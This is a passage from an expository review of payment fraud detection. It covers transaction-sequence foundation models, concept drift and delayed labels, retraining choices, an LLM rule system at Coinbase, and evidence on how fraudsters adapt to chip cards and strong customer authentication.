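The sequence part of Antom's model has its own paper. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT-Seq*, explain the matching task in detail. They cut each history in two, with the older 60% on one side, and reduced the newer part to 24 numbers describing its amounts, its timing and how often the card, device or other details changed. The model turns the older part into a list of numbers, and training rewards it for picking out the right summary from a set of candidates:

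L = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between history *i* and summary *j*, and the constant τ controls how sharply the model must distinguish them.

The choice of candidates mattered most. If they come from random customers, the model can succeed by using differences in payment count, such as three versus 300, which are of little help in detecting fraud. The team therefore used only candidates with a similar number, size and timing of payments. On the wallet business, with 10% of the labels, recall in the top 0.5% was 24.6% with matched candidates and 5.6% with random ones. Even pairing histories with the wrong customer's summary gave 14.6%. Each variant was run only once, but the gap is far wider than the usual variation.

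Matched candidates push the model to learn finer habits, such as how a customer switches cards. In one history from the dataset, a fraudster had a payment rejected and tried again with a new card on the same device. After another rejection, the fraudster changed both card and device but kept the same internet address, and this third attempt succeeded two minutes after the first. The model represents every card and device as a fixed pattern of bits, so each change is directly visible in its input.

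The team also trained XGBoost on the risk indicators that Ant's production system had accumulated over several years. With all the labels, recall in the top 0.5% was:

| Business | Payments without any history | XGBoost on hand-made indicators | Sequence model from scratch | TRIDENT-Seq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | 0.5% | 4.3% | 10.4% | 28.3% |
| Shopping | 31% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 9.6% |
| Small merchants | 77% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 14.3% |

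Small merchants gain even though most of their payments have no history, because the 23% with a history contain 86% of the fraud.

Ant then ran a randomised trial on live payments from 8 June to 14 October 2026, which is much stronger evidence than a test on past data. It split about 28 million payments between TRIDENT-Seq, a regularly refitted XGBoost and another neural network. For the small merchants, all three scored payments without intervening until early August, so that no fraud was interrupted. The 0.5% of payments that TRIDENT-Seq scored as riskiest contained 30% of the fraud, compared with 7% for XGBoost. From August each system made real decisions with the same 0.5% limit on interventions, and TRIDENT-Seq's chargeback rate was 28% lower than XGBoost's (95% confidence interval 11% to 42%).

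The two stages agree reasonably well. Stopping 30% of fraud instead of 7% leaves 70% instead of 93%, so catching four times as much fraud in the top 0.5% cuts losses by only about a quarter. Across all the businesses in the trial, the chargeback rate was 38% lower. Ant monitored false declines but did not publish them. Because the limit on interventions was equal, TRIDENT-Seq probably did not block more genuine customers.

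The Antom paper reports the same trial, with the same reductions and response times, as evidence for the 3-in-1 model. Its figures for training with few labels also match TRIDENT-Seq's exactly. So the trial counts as evidence only once, and it does not show what the tables and graphs add to a sequence model with about 93 million parameters.

### Models at Visa, Revolut, Nubank and Stripe

Yeh and colleagues trained Visa's TREASURE on about 6 billion payments by 30 million cardholders. It predicts details of the next payment, such as the merchant and amount, along with signals about the current one, including whether it was abnormal. Here "abnormal" means that a payment does not fit the cardholder's normal behaviour, which is not quite the same as fraud. On payments from a later month, TREASURE was 112% better than Visa's deployed system on a confidential measure (the paper rounds this to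 111%). The test used past payments, and Visa was still working towards deployment. Another Visa model, *TransactionGPT* (2025), uses three linked Transformers for the fields of a payment, the payment as a whole and the sequence of payments.

In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained a model for the digital bank Revolut on 24 billion events from 26 million customers, including payments, trading, app use and messages. The model learned by filling in details that the team had hidden. Compared with Revolut's existing fraud model, the largest version raised precision by 17% and recall by 65%. These gains are relative and the underlying figures are unpublished, so precision could have risen from 20% to 23% or from 60% to 70%. The team also tested the model without the latest events, which often arrive too late during bursts of payments. Removing them lowered precision and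 recall by no more than 0.2%.

Ostroukhov and colleagues report that Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, pretrains its nuFormer model on transaction sequences and then joins it to a second network for tabular features during fine-tuning. *TRIDENT-Seq* lists Stripe among the payment companies that report similar models in production.

### What the gains are measured against

Most of these comparisons are with the company's own previous system, and a new model can look good just because the old one was weak. Visa and Revolut do not describe their previous systems in enough detail to judge how strong they were, but their papers also include a fairer comparison between the same network with and without the broader training.

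When Yeh and colleagues trained their network only to detect abnormal payments, it was 96% better than Visa's deployed system. Training it on the other tasks as well raised this to 112%. At Revolut, the medium-sized model had 66% higher recall than the old system, but only 17% higher than the same network trained from scratch on fraud labels. The network without pretraining must therefore have had about 42% higher recall than the old system. For precision, by contrast, pretraining accounted for most of a 12% gain. Much of the improvement these papers credit to foundation models thus comes from applying a Transformer to the full history, which a company with enough labels could do without pretraining.

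Outsiders cannot rerun any of these tests because the payments are private. Revolut gives only relative results, Visa does not name the fields it used, and the Antom paper leaves out the detailed architecture, though Ant says it plans to share more with third parties. TRIDENT-Seq reports absolute scores, settings and confidence intervals, enough for another company to try the method on its own data.

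Ant has also tested its competitors' designs. Its team rebuilt TransactionGPT from Visa's description and pretrained it on Ant's data. The rebuilt model beat a network trained from scratch in all six tests. On the shopping business with full labels, it also beat TRIDENT-Seq, catching 11.4% of the fraud against 9.6%. Ant had no reason to favour a competitor's design, so this is the best available sign that a pretraining method can work outside the company that invented it. However, PANTHER, another pretrained model, did worse than a network trained from scratch on the shopping business.

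The comparison on public data is a weaker test. On IBM's simulated set of 24 million card payments, Antom's model had a PR-AUC of 0.383, against 0.341 for Ant's version of PRAGMA, but PRAGMA had the better F1 score and caught more fraud in the 0.1% of payments it ranked riskiest. The comparison included only neural models, not boosted trees, which are the obvious baseline for tabular payment data.

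### Do learned sequences replace hand-made features?

The Antom team removed each kind of input in turn and measured the result on a sample of Ant's payments:

| Inputs | PR-AUC | Recall in the top 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence, table and graph | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Sequence and table | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| Sequence and graph | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Sequence only | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| Table and graph | 1.1% | 1.8% |
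| Table only | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Sequences clearly matter most here, and the other inputs seem to add to them, although scores for the smaller combinations varied by about one percentage point between runs. The table-only model caught 0.3% of the fraud in the top 0.5% of payments, where random picking would catch 0.5%, so it had learned nothing useful about the riskiest payments. It is a poor substitute for a well-tuned boosted tree with hundreds of velocity features. TRIDENT-Seq does not settle the comparison either, because XGBoost had only the hand-made indicators and the sequence model had only the payment history. Han and colleagues name combining the two as a next step.

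Revolut's results also support keeping both. Adding profile data, such as the customer's balance band, plan and the dates of certain first events, raised the small model's fraud precision by 47% and its recall by 86% compared with using events alone. A fraud team would normally put in much of that information by hand.

Hand-made features also remain in the new models. TRIDENT-Seq learns to match 24 numbers, including the average and spread of amounts, the regularity of the gaps between payments and the rate at which cards and devices change. In a second training task, it predicts counts and amounts over the last 75, 150 and 300 payments. These are effectively aggregated features, used as training targets instead of inputs.

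Older features also have the advantage that people can understand them. An investigator can explain to a customer that the bank blocked a card after five payments in 20 minutes. In *CADENCE*, a paper on business lending, Wu and Huang (2026) object that the outputs of general-purpose payment models are opaque to the people who set credit policy. Fraud teams face the same difficulty. A card that is new to a merchant has no sequence to learn from, so its score still depends on the amount, device, address and merchant.

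## Delayed labels and concept drift

A fraud classifier scores payments that are newer than any it was trained on, which is a problem because customers and thieves change their behaviour over time. The labels that would reveal a change arrive late, cover only some payments and depend partly on the classifier's own decisions.

### What counts as drift

Write X for a payment's features and Y for its true status, with 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. Concept drift between two dates, t and u, is a change in their joint distribution, the probability of each combination of features and status:

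Pₜ(X, Y) ≠ Pᵤ(X, Y)

No two days match exactly, so Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, count a difference as drift only when it exceeds a chosen threshold. The joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) is the distribution of payment features, and P(Y | X) is the probability that a payment with given features is fraud. Researchers call drift virtual when only P(X) changes and real when P(Y | X) changes.

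To illustrate virtual drift, suppose that 0.5% of a bank's online payments and 0.02% of its shop payments are fraud. If the online share of payments grows from 20% to 40%, the overall fraud rate rises from 0.12% to 0.21%, although the rate for each type of payment has not changed. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) argues that such drift may need no response, because the boundary between fraud and legitimate payments has not moved. That seems right for a classifier trained on many online payments. One trained on few may score them badly, and investigators will have more alerts to check in either case.

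Real drift changes the probability of fraud for the same feature values. Mao and colleagues, who worked on fraud at Microsoft, charted ten products and found that fraudsters concentrated on one on 1 March and a different one by 15 April. By then, an order for the newly targeted product was more likely to be fraudulent than a March order for it with the same amount, country and device.

Fraudsters need not do anything for real drift to happen. By Bayes' rule,

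P(fraud | x) = P(x | fraud) · P(fraud) / P(x)

so the risk of a payment with features x falls if more genuine customers start making such payments. In the earlier Christmas example, extra legitimate bursts of purchases made every burst less suspicious, with no change in what thieves did.

Sometimes only the proportion of fraud changes, while frauds and genuine payments each look the same as before. The classifier then still ranks payments as well as before, and the bank can correct its probabilities and thresholds without retraining. Precision can drop either because fraud has become rarer or because the ranking has deteriorated, so Prati and de Faria recommend monitoring recall and the false-positive rate instead. In their tests on synthetic data and four real datasets, a drift detector that monitored these two rates raised no extra false alarms when the class proportions changed, unlike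 detectors that monitored the overall error rate.

### How a classifier shapes its own training data

Besides investigators' findings and chargebacks, Mao and colleagues describe a third kind of feedback, the system's own rejections, which are available almost immediately but may be wrong.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues formally modelled how labels reach the classifier. On day t, every payment is scored by a classifier trained the day before, and investigators check the cards used for the k riskiest. Their findings on those cards' recent payments form a small feedback set, Fₜ. On the same day, the bank receives labels for all payments made δ days earlier, where δ is the label delay, and these payments form a much larger set, Dₜ₋δ. The bank trains the next classifier on both sets and uses it to select the next day's alerts.

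The feedback set covers only cards that already looked suspicious, a problem known as sample selection bias. Its share of fraud also depends on how well the previous classifier worked. If half the alerts are correct, about half the checked payments are fraud, compared with 0.2% of all payments. A new fraud scheme that the classifier scores as safe produces no quick labels, and the bank learns of it only when customers complain.

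A standard remedy for selection bias is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the payments to be scored. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that this did not work on investigators' feedback. They also ruled out asking investigators to check a more varied sample, because every call about a probably genuine payment leaves less time for suspicious ones.

Blocking payments distorts a fraud model's performance figures more than delayed labels do, because it affects which payments get labelled. According to Prati and de Faria, a delay unrelated to the classifier's decisions only makes the figures out of date, but they are biased if the decisions determine which labels arrive.

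Suppose a merchant receives 1,000 orders of one risky type, and 300 of them are fraud. It blocks 900, including 295 of the frauds, and approves 100, including the other five. There are several ways to train the next classifier on these orders:

| Treatment of the 900 blocked orders | Fraud rate the classifier learns |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5% |
| Count them all as fraud | 90.5% |
| Approve a random 1 in 50, and count each of those 50 times | About 30% |

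If refused orders are left out of the training data, the classifier learns that such orders are fairly safe. It may start approving them, and the merchant will rediscover the risk through losses. Counting them all as fraud treats every earlier refusal as correct, and a wrongly refused customer's label is corrected only if the customer complains. Approving a random sample of these orders gives the right answer on average, but here it lets through only about six frauds, so the estimate is rough.

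### Separate models for quick and slow labels

An obvious way to use both kinds of label is to pool them in one training set. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, trained two models instead and averaged their scores:

score = ½ · P_F(fraud | x) + ½ · P_D(fraud | x)

P_F comes from a random forest trained only on investigators' feedback from the last seven days, which covers 700 payments at 100 alerts a day. P_D comes from a second forest trained on 16 days of payments whose labels have arrived. Because this training set contains millions of payments, each of the forest's 100 trees is trained on all the frauds and an equally large random sample of the genuine payments. Both forests are retrained every day.

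The team replayed two sets of real European card payments, 21.8 million from September 2013 to January 2014 and 7.6 million from the summer and autumn of 2014. They assumed that all labels arrive after seven days, and measured the share of the 100 daily alerts that were fraudulent.

| Training data | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed labels only | 0.540 | 0.549 |
| Both kinds, pooled | 0.563 | 0.559 |
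| Feedback only | 0.609 | 0.596 |
| Two models, averaged | 0.697 | 0.657 |

On the 2013 data, investigators would have found about 70 frauds a day instead of 56 with the same number of calls. There were about 304 frauds a day, so recall rose from about 19% to 23%. The averaged model was significantly better than the other three on both datasets. A version that replaced the 16-day forest with 16 one-day forests gave similar gains.

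Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give two reasons why a forest learned more from 700 payments than from 2.5 million. The feedback is newer, and it involves the same task as the alerts, separating frauds from genuine payments that look like fraud. Pooling hides this information because each tree in the pooled forest draws only about one genuine payment in 500, so on average it sees fewer than one of the roughly 300 false alarms that investigators have recently cleared.

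The team also spliced months together to create a sudden change. In one test, October 2013 was followed directly by September 2014. The pooled and averaged models had almost the same precision before the join, 0.758 and 0.788, but fell to 0.391 and 0.594 in the month after it. A sudden change does not always make the task harder, since all the models did better after another of the three splices.

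The labels in these tests are tidier than they are in practice. If labels took more than seven days to arrive, the second forest would be trained on older data and the feedback would probably be more valuable. Because the training data contains extra fraud, a bank would also have to convert the averaged score to a probability before comparing it with a cost-based threshold.

In their 2017 paper, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues extended the test to more than 75 million online payments over three years. They again recommended separate models and kept the equal weights. The 2015 paper suggests a bank might give the feedback model more weight when behaviour is changing quickly.

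### Holidays and the pandemic

The precision of every model in the 2013 test fell sharply in December, which the team attributes to cardholders shopping differently before Christmas. Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) measured such changes directly in *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, using 92 days of face-to-face payments from the Belgian data described earlier.

In one study, researchers trained a random forest for each pair of days to predict which day a payment came from, using 20,000 payments from each day for training and another 5,000 from each for testing. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is about 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A score near 0 means the forest could not distinguish the two days because customers behaved alike on both. The researchers used the scores for all pairs as a table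 of distances between days, then sorted the days into groups of similar ones.

Four groups emerged, and they matched the Belgian calendar almost perfectly:

- ordinary working days
- Saturdays and most Fridays
- Sundays and public holidays
- weekdays in the Easter school holidays

The method does not use fraud labels, so it can give a warning without waiting for chargebacks. For the same reason, it detects only changes in P(X), the distribution of the input features, and cannot detect whether the signs of fraud have changed.

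Lucas and colleagues gave a fraud classifier the type of day as an extra feature. Its average PR-AUC over five test weeks rose from 0.199 to 0.204, but the score fell in two of those weeks. The gain was much smaller than the variation between weeks. Without the feature, the weekly score ranged from 0.131 to 0.288 and did not follow the calendar. It was above average in the first week of the school holidays and well below average in the second. The team warns that the gain might vanish once the classifier has good aggregated features.

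A bank can prepare for holidays because they recur, but data from 2019 could not have prepared it for the pandemic. When shops closed in spring 2020, people who had always paid in person began to order online, often from merchants they had never used. First-time merchants, new delivery addresses and sudden rises in online spending are warning signs in ordinary years, but they were now common among genuine customers. This was real drift, because the same features now indicated a lower risk. Features that compare a card with its own past were especially exposed, since past behaviour no longer showed what was normal. They would also have recovered first, as the new habits filled the 30-day windows.

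### Purchases made by AI shopping agents

AI shopping agents are programs that search for products and pay on a customer's behalf. The customer is genuine, but many of the signals described earlier no longer describe the customer. The device may be a browser in a data centre, with an internet address far from the cardholder's home. There is no typing rhythm, and checkout may take only seconds. The agent can also buy at 3 a.m., or place five orders in a minute at shops the customer has never visited.

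Automated card testing looks much like purchasing by shopping agents. Suppose 2,500 of a merchant's million monthly orders come from a new device and pass through the checkout within five seconds, and 500 of these are fraudulent. The fraud rate for this pattern is 20%. If shopping agents then add 10,000 genuine monthly orders with the same pattern, only 1% of the merchant's order volume, the rate falls to 500 in 12,500, or 4%. A classifier that still treats the pattern as a 20% risk will challenge or decline thousands of genuine customers.

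Retraining would correct this if the orders went through. If the merchant declines them, it never learns whether they were legitimate, and the selection bias described above can preserve the mistake indefinitely. Step-up authentication is better than a decline because a customer who confirms the purchase also supplies a label, but an agent may be unable to complete the check while its owner is away. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a classifier trained to accept fast, automated checkouts will also accept a fraudster's script.

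As of December 2026, there seem to be no published measurements of how purchases by agents affect the precision or false-decline rate of a card fraud classifier. Measuring this effect would require merchants to record which orders came from agents. A classifier could then use separate baselines for the speed, time of day and device of agent orders, much as a day-type feature can separate Sundays from Mondays.

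### Retraining in batches or payment by payment

If behaviour keeps changing, updating the classifier with every new label seems natural, and data-stream specialists have built many models that do this. The usual alternative is batch retraining, in which the bank collects labels for a month or so and then trains a new model.

Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, compared these two approaches on data from the French banking group BPCE about bank transfers rather than cards. Whenever a customer adds a new payee account, a model predicts whether anyone will use that account for fraud within 30 days. Fewer than one account in 1,000 was fraudulent. The bank identifies most of these within days, and labels an account genuine if it has not been identified as fraudulent after 30 days.

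This delay should favour the payment-by-payment approach, which can learn from a September fraud in September, whereas a batch model has to wait until early November. The team tuned and trained all the models on data from September to November 2021, then tested them on each month from January to August 2022.

| Method | Average PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest, updated with each label | 0.142 |
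| XGBoost, never retrained | 0.199 |
| XGBoost, retrained monthly on one month | 0.192 |
| Average of the last three monthly XGBoost models | 0.207 |
| XGBoost, retrained monthly on three months | 0.234 |

The adaptive random forest was the best of the models that learned one label at a time, but XGBoost trained on three months beat it in every month. Retraining on a single month was slightly worse than not retraining, probably because a month contained only about 500 frauds, too few to replace what the original model had learned from three months.

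The model that was never retrained performed best of all in March, which suggests that some old fraud schemes had returned. It fell behind later in the year, and by July its PR-AUC was 0.128, compared with 0.181 for the model retrained on three months of data.

Many data-stream models contain a detector that discards old knowledge when the error rate changes. Amekoe and colleagues found that a single decision tree had a PR-AUC of 0.088 without such a detector and 0.020 with one. They suggest that genuine payments dominate the error rate when fraud is this rare, so the detector may throw away the branches that recognise fraud. This fits Prati and de Faria's objection to monitoring the overall error rate.

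These results come from one bank and one type of transfer fraud, and the team could try at most 15 settings per model. They are still useful evidence for card fraud, because both problems involve rare fraud and late labels.

### Artificial frauds and late labels

Creating artificial fraud examples, as SMOTE does, could make up for a shortage of recent ones, but it could also reinforce an outdated decision boundary. Awad and Sengar tested whether it helps when labels are late.

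One study compared 15 data-stream classifiers, nine of which used resampling, on six synthetic and six real datasets. It also tested an alternative called re-evaluation, in which the model scores a payment again while its label is pending, using what it has since learned from other labels. On the synthetic data, re-evaluation accounted for most of the recovery in performance. On the real data, adding resampling to re-evaluation gave a statistically detectable benefit for only one of the nine classifiers, a naive Bayes model with no built-in way to adapt to drift.

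On the European card set, one of the real datasets, longer delays made almost no difference, and the best resampling method raised the G-mean from 0.897 to 0.902. The G-mean is the square root of the product of recall on frauds and recall on genuine payments. It can be high even when most alerts are false. A classifier that catches 90% of frauds while flagging 10% of genuine payments has a G-mean of 0.90, but on this dataset only 1.5% of its alerts would be frauds.

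Awad and Sengar set the label delay as a share of each dataset, up to 1%. Their card dataset covers two days, so its longest delay was about half an hour, whereas real labels can take weeks. Their result therefore does not show that banks can ignore label delay.

Re-evaluation also has limited use in payments. Amekoe and colleagues point out that a fraud system usually cannot make several predictions on the same case. A second score cannot undo an approval, though it could still lead the bank to block the card before the next purchase.

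### Updating features or rules instead of the model

A classifier can also follow drift without retraining if its inputs include recent information about fraud. Mao and colleagues gave a fixed model the fraud rates of each product, e-mail domain, billing country and device combination over the last four and eight weeks, refreshed daily. If the four-week rate is above the eight-week rate, fraudsters have recently moved towards that product.

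They also used the weight of evidence, a measure borrowed from credit scoring:

WoE(x) = ln( share of frauds with x / share of genuine payments with x )

A product that accounts for 10% of frauds and 2% of genuine orders scores ln(10/2), or 1.6. If fraudsters abandon it and its share of frauds drops to 1%, the score falls to −0.7. Because the model has learned to associate high scores with fraud, it can respond to a newly targeted product that was safe in its training data.

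With the false-positive rate fixed at 0.5%, these features raised recall by a relative 2% for one of Microsoft's business partners and 12% for another. The team split the payments between training and testing at random, so both sets covered the same months. The results show that the features are informative, but they are weak evidence that the features keep working as fraud changes. The features also depend on delayed labels, as do the merchant fraud rates described earlier.

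*SR-Fraud*, from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, updates a set of rules instead. A language model reads the current payment and the customer's recent ones and assigns a risk level from 1 to 5. Levels 4 and 5 mean a block. Once a week, a second language model reviews confirmed outcomes and proposes new rules, and an ordinary program checks each proposal against past labels before accepting it. The rules can only block a level 3 payment or release a level 4 payment, so a bad rule cannot overturn a confident decision.

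Blocked payments have no labels here either. To judge whether some level 4 payments are safe to release, the program checks similar level 3 payments that went through.

Coinbase's team compared the rules with CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, by replaying nine weeks of payments. The rules could use only outcomes that were at least two weeks old. The sample of 16,140 payments included all 813 confirmed frauds but only some of the genuine payments, so its 5% fraud rate is artificially high.

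| Difference from a CatBoost model that is never retrained | Precision | Recall | Share of fraudulent money caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, periodically retrained | +4.2 points | +4.1 points | +3.9 points |
| Language model without rules | −0.9 | +5.0 | −7.6 |
| Language model with weekly rules | +4.5 | +12.3 | +11.7 |

The full system had a statistically clear advantage over the retrained CatBoost in recall and in monetary terms, but not in precision. It blocked 6.1% of payments, compared with CatBoost's 5%, which explains some of the extra recall, but the team reports that the advantage held when both blocked the same number.

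In the eighth week, there was a burst of 206 small frauds. The language model caught many more of them than either CatBoost model, with recall 38 points above the one that was never retrained. The weekly rules could not have reflected this burst, because its labels arrived after the test ended. The language model detected it from the customers' recent payments, so payment history can reveal a new attack weeks before any labels arrive.

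The weekly check on new rules matters. When the language model instead kept free-text notes on past mistakes, it blocked far too many payments, between 15% and 41% depending on the model. Speed is the main limitation. *SR-Fraud* took 1.5 seconds per payment on average, so Coinbase's design sends it only the payments that a faster model has flagged as risky or ambiguous.

### Choosing a retraining interval and window

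A bank that retrains has to decide how often to do it and how far back the training data should go. Both choices affect how old the training data are. If labels take δ days, the window covers w days and the bank retrains every r days, the average training payment is about this old when the model uses it:

average age = δ + w/2 + r/2

With a 30-day label delay, this gives:

| Retraining interval | Training window | Average age of training data |
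|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| 30 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| 7 days | 90 days | 79 days |
| 1 day | 90 days | 76 days |

Moving from monthly to daily retraining shortens the delay by only about 15 days on average. No retraining schedule can shorten the 30-day wait for labels, which is why investigators' feedback and recent fraud rates are valuable.

In the BPCE results, the 90-day window produced the better model despite its older training data, because it held three times as many frauds. The number of frauds may therefore be a better guide to window length than the number of days. BPCE's data contained about 500 frauds a month, whereas the European card processor saw 304 a day, so its 16-day window held almost 4,900. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried windows of 1, 8 and 24 days and found 16 a good compromise between precision and computing time.

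The safest way to choose an interval and window is to replay the past year. For each combination, the bank trains on the labels it would have had on each date and scores the payments that followed. It then compares the combinations by the money saved after deducting the cost of false declines and investigators' time. The replay should include a December, because a bank with a 16-day window and a seven-day label delay will score early January's payments with a model trained entirely on Christmas shopping.

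Retraining only when a detector reports drift saves work, and suits sudden changes better than gradual ones. But the detector needs enough labelled frauds. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, Prati and de Faria's formula implies that a sample needs about 2,300 labelled payments for a 99% chance of including at least one fraud. Measuring recall to within about five percentage points takes around 400 frauds, or 200,000 payments. When frauds come in bursts, the gaps between them are longer and the wait is less predictable.

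Computing time is a modest part of the burden of adapting to drift. On Amekoe and colleagues' synthetic data, monthly-style retraining of XGBoost took less than half as long as updating the adaptive random forest label by label. Averaging three XGBoost models took three times as long as using one, and much of the extra time falls on scoring, which a payment system must do quickly.

Staff time is probably the larger cost of retraining. Every new model needs testing, new thresholds and a check that the existing rules still work with it. Frequent automatic retraining leaves less time for these checks and gives anyone who can plant misleading payments more chances to influence the model. A bank can limit the risk by running both models for a while and acting only on the old model's scores. The comparison takes at least as long as the labels take to arrive, so a cautious bank with a 30-day delay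 deploys each new model about a month later to confirm that it is better.

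## How fraudsters have changed their behaviour in practice

Fraudsters can adapt to a bank's fraud model or to other controls, and the difference matters for defence. A thief who stops cloning cards because shops now read chips doesn't need to know anything about the model, while one who finds out which payments the model accepts and keeps to them has adapted to it. There is plenty of public evidence that fraudsters adapt to other controls but very little that they adapt to models, partly because outsiders rarely learn why a bank declined a payment.

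### Chip cards in the United States

A magnetic stripe carries the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate of the card. But a chip produces a new code for each payment. The US payments industry moved to chip cards in 2015, and the usual account is that card fraud then moved from shops to the internet.

Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, tracked these rates through 2023 for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. The data cover only non-prepaid debit cards. Hayashi separates dual-message networks such as Visa and Mastercard, which authorise and settle a payment in two steps, from single-message networks such as Star, NYCE and Pulse, which do both at once.

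| Fraud per $100 spent in shops | Dual-message, 2021 | Dual-message, 2023 | Single-message, 2021 | Single-message, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 8.9 cents | 8.0 cents | 1.7 cents | 2.2 cents |
| All in-store fraud | 14.9 cents | 14.2 cents | 3.7 cents | 5.1 cents |

On the single-message networks, the in-store fraud rate fell and the card-not-present rate rose until 2021, as expected if chips had simply pushed fraud online. On the dual-message networks, however, the in-store rate rose between 2015 and 2021, and even counterfeit fraud, which chips were meant to stop, did not decline. Fraud with lost or stolen cards rose on both kinds of network throughout. Fraudsters in shops may have switched to these cards because a chip proves that the card is genuine but not that its owner is holding it.

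The card-not-present rate had been climbing since 2011, four years before the change, so chips cannot explain all of the rise. Between 2021 and 2023 it rose by about 1.3 cents per $100 on dual-message networks and by more than 10 cents on single-message ones. Single-message networks handled only 5% of card-not-present debit spending, so the overall rise, weighted by spending, was under 2 cents.

Displacement was therefore partial at most, and shops remained a worthwhile target. Hayashi puts in-store fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) at 0.7 cents per €100 in 2023, a small fraction of either US rate.

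### Strong customer authentication in Europe

Strong customer authentication became a legal requirement in the EEA in 2020. Fraudulent payments with cards issued there came to €1.3 billion in 2024, or 0.033% of card spending, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank based the report on figures from the area's payment providers.

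Secondary accounts disagree about how fast card fraud grew because the EBA and ECB publish two figures. The value of fraudulent card payments rose by 4%, while the losses that banks, customers and others recorded rose by 29%, to €1.329 billion. EBA (2025) reported the second figure in its press release. The 4% is the better measure of what fraudsters did in 2024, because providers may record a loss long after the payment, and total losses also depend on how much stolen money they recover.

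Within the EEA, card payments without strong customer authentication had twice the fraud rate of payments with it. When the merchant's payment provider was outside the EEA, where the law may not require authentication, the card fraud rate was 17 times the domestic rate. These ratios don't isolate the effect of authentication, because payments were not randomly assigned to it and foreign merchants differ in other ways. But authenticated card payments had consistently lower fraud rates from 2022 to 2024, both inside and outside the EEA, so authentication probably reduces fraud.

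Meanwhile, fraudsters increasingly persuaded customers to pay them directly. Manipulation of the payer accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Credit transfer fraud grew by 24% to €2.5 billion in 2024, so the value of fraud by manipulation rose from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while all other credit transfer fraud fell slightly. Identity checks offer little protection against manipulation, because the victim passes them. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on credit transfers, compared with 38% on cards.

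Manipulation is much less common on cards, but its share of card fraud by value rose from 6% in early 2022 to 9% in late 2024. These figures are consistent with authentication having pushed criminals towards deceiving people, but they do not prove it, because the series starts two years after the requirement did and scams may have grown for other reasons.

#### Fraud among exempted payments

Some payments may skip the check, and EBA and ECB suggest that fraudsters aim for these exemptions. Their evidence is that most exempted remote card payments have fraud rates above the 0.033% average for all cards. That average is a poor yardstick because it includes payments in shops, where fraud is rare. The rate for all remote card payments was 0.091%, and by that standard the excess is small:

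| Reason for skipping the check, remote card payments | Fraud rate, late 2024 |
|---|---|
| Real-time analysis rated the payment low-risk | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.11% |
| Merchant charged the card under an earlier agreement | 0.12% |
| Recurring payment | 0.13% |

The first row is the closest that public European data come to measuring fraud against an automated risk assessment. Payments that passed this assessment were only slightly safer than average, when they should have been much safer. Fraudsters may have learned to look low-risk, or the lack of an identity check may have cancelled out the benefit of choosing safer payments. The published totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

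The average fraudulent card payment was €76 in 2024, about twice the average card payment and more than the average remote payment, which works out at roughly €56. The EBA and ECB suggest that criminals may keep card payments small to avoid detection or authentication. Some probably do, but it is not the typical pattern.

### Stolen data, one-time codes and card testing

Recorded Future monitors criminal markets and channels. Its counts depend on which ones it covers, so the trends are more useful than the totals.

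Criminals offered about 142 million stolen card records for sale on dark web marketplaces in 2025, 19% fewer than in 2024. They gave away a similar number, 26% more than in 2024. Of the records for sale that were stolen in card-not-present payments, 82% included the victim's e-mail address or phone number, up from 73%. A criminal can use those details to contact the cardholder and try to obtain information missing from the card data.

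Fraudsters often still need a one-time passcode. Recorded Future attributes the growth in passcode theft to stronger authentication, and links much of it to digital wallets. If a criminal uses a stolen passcode to add someone's card to a phone, later payments from that phone look trustworthy, which weakens the signals a classifier would use at checkout. Recorded Future therefore recommends looking for fraud when someone adds the card to a wallet.

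Recorded Future gives the same explanation for purchase scams, in which a fake shop takes a payment that the cardholder approves. It identified more than 3,600 merchant accounts behind such scams in 2025. The growth rate is unclear because the company gives it as 2.5 times in one place and more than fourfold in another.

Card testing gives a stronger hint that criminals are avoiding detection. Recorded Future found more than 1,350 merchants whose payment systems criminals had used to test cards, and 94% of them were new to it, up from 90% a year earlier. It believes that criminals prefer new merchants because banks eventually flag the old ones. Switching merchants would weaken any feature based on a merchant's past fraud, which already lags because fraud labels arrive late. The velocity signature of testing, many small attempts in a short time, would remain. But criminals would also have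 reason to switch if they faced a simple blocklist or if a merchant fixed its checkout, so switching is not a sign that they have studied a model.

There is some evidence that criminals are interested in evading behavioural detection. In April 2025 a criminal posted about how AI shopping agents might imitate human behaviour to get around controls based on behaviour or devices. Recorded Future reports that the post prompted wider discussion among criminals, but gives no count of frauds committed this way.

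### What fraudsters do after a decline

All of these sources count frauds, but to see how individual fraudsters make decisions, researchers need whole sequences of payments, including the ones that failed. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses such sequences from Ant International. Its system, PaySeqGen, infers fraudsters' preferences from past payments and then generates new fraudulent sequences for training detectors.

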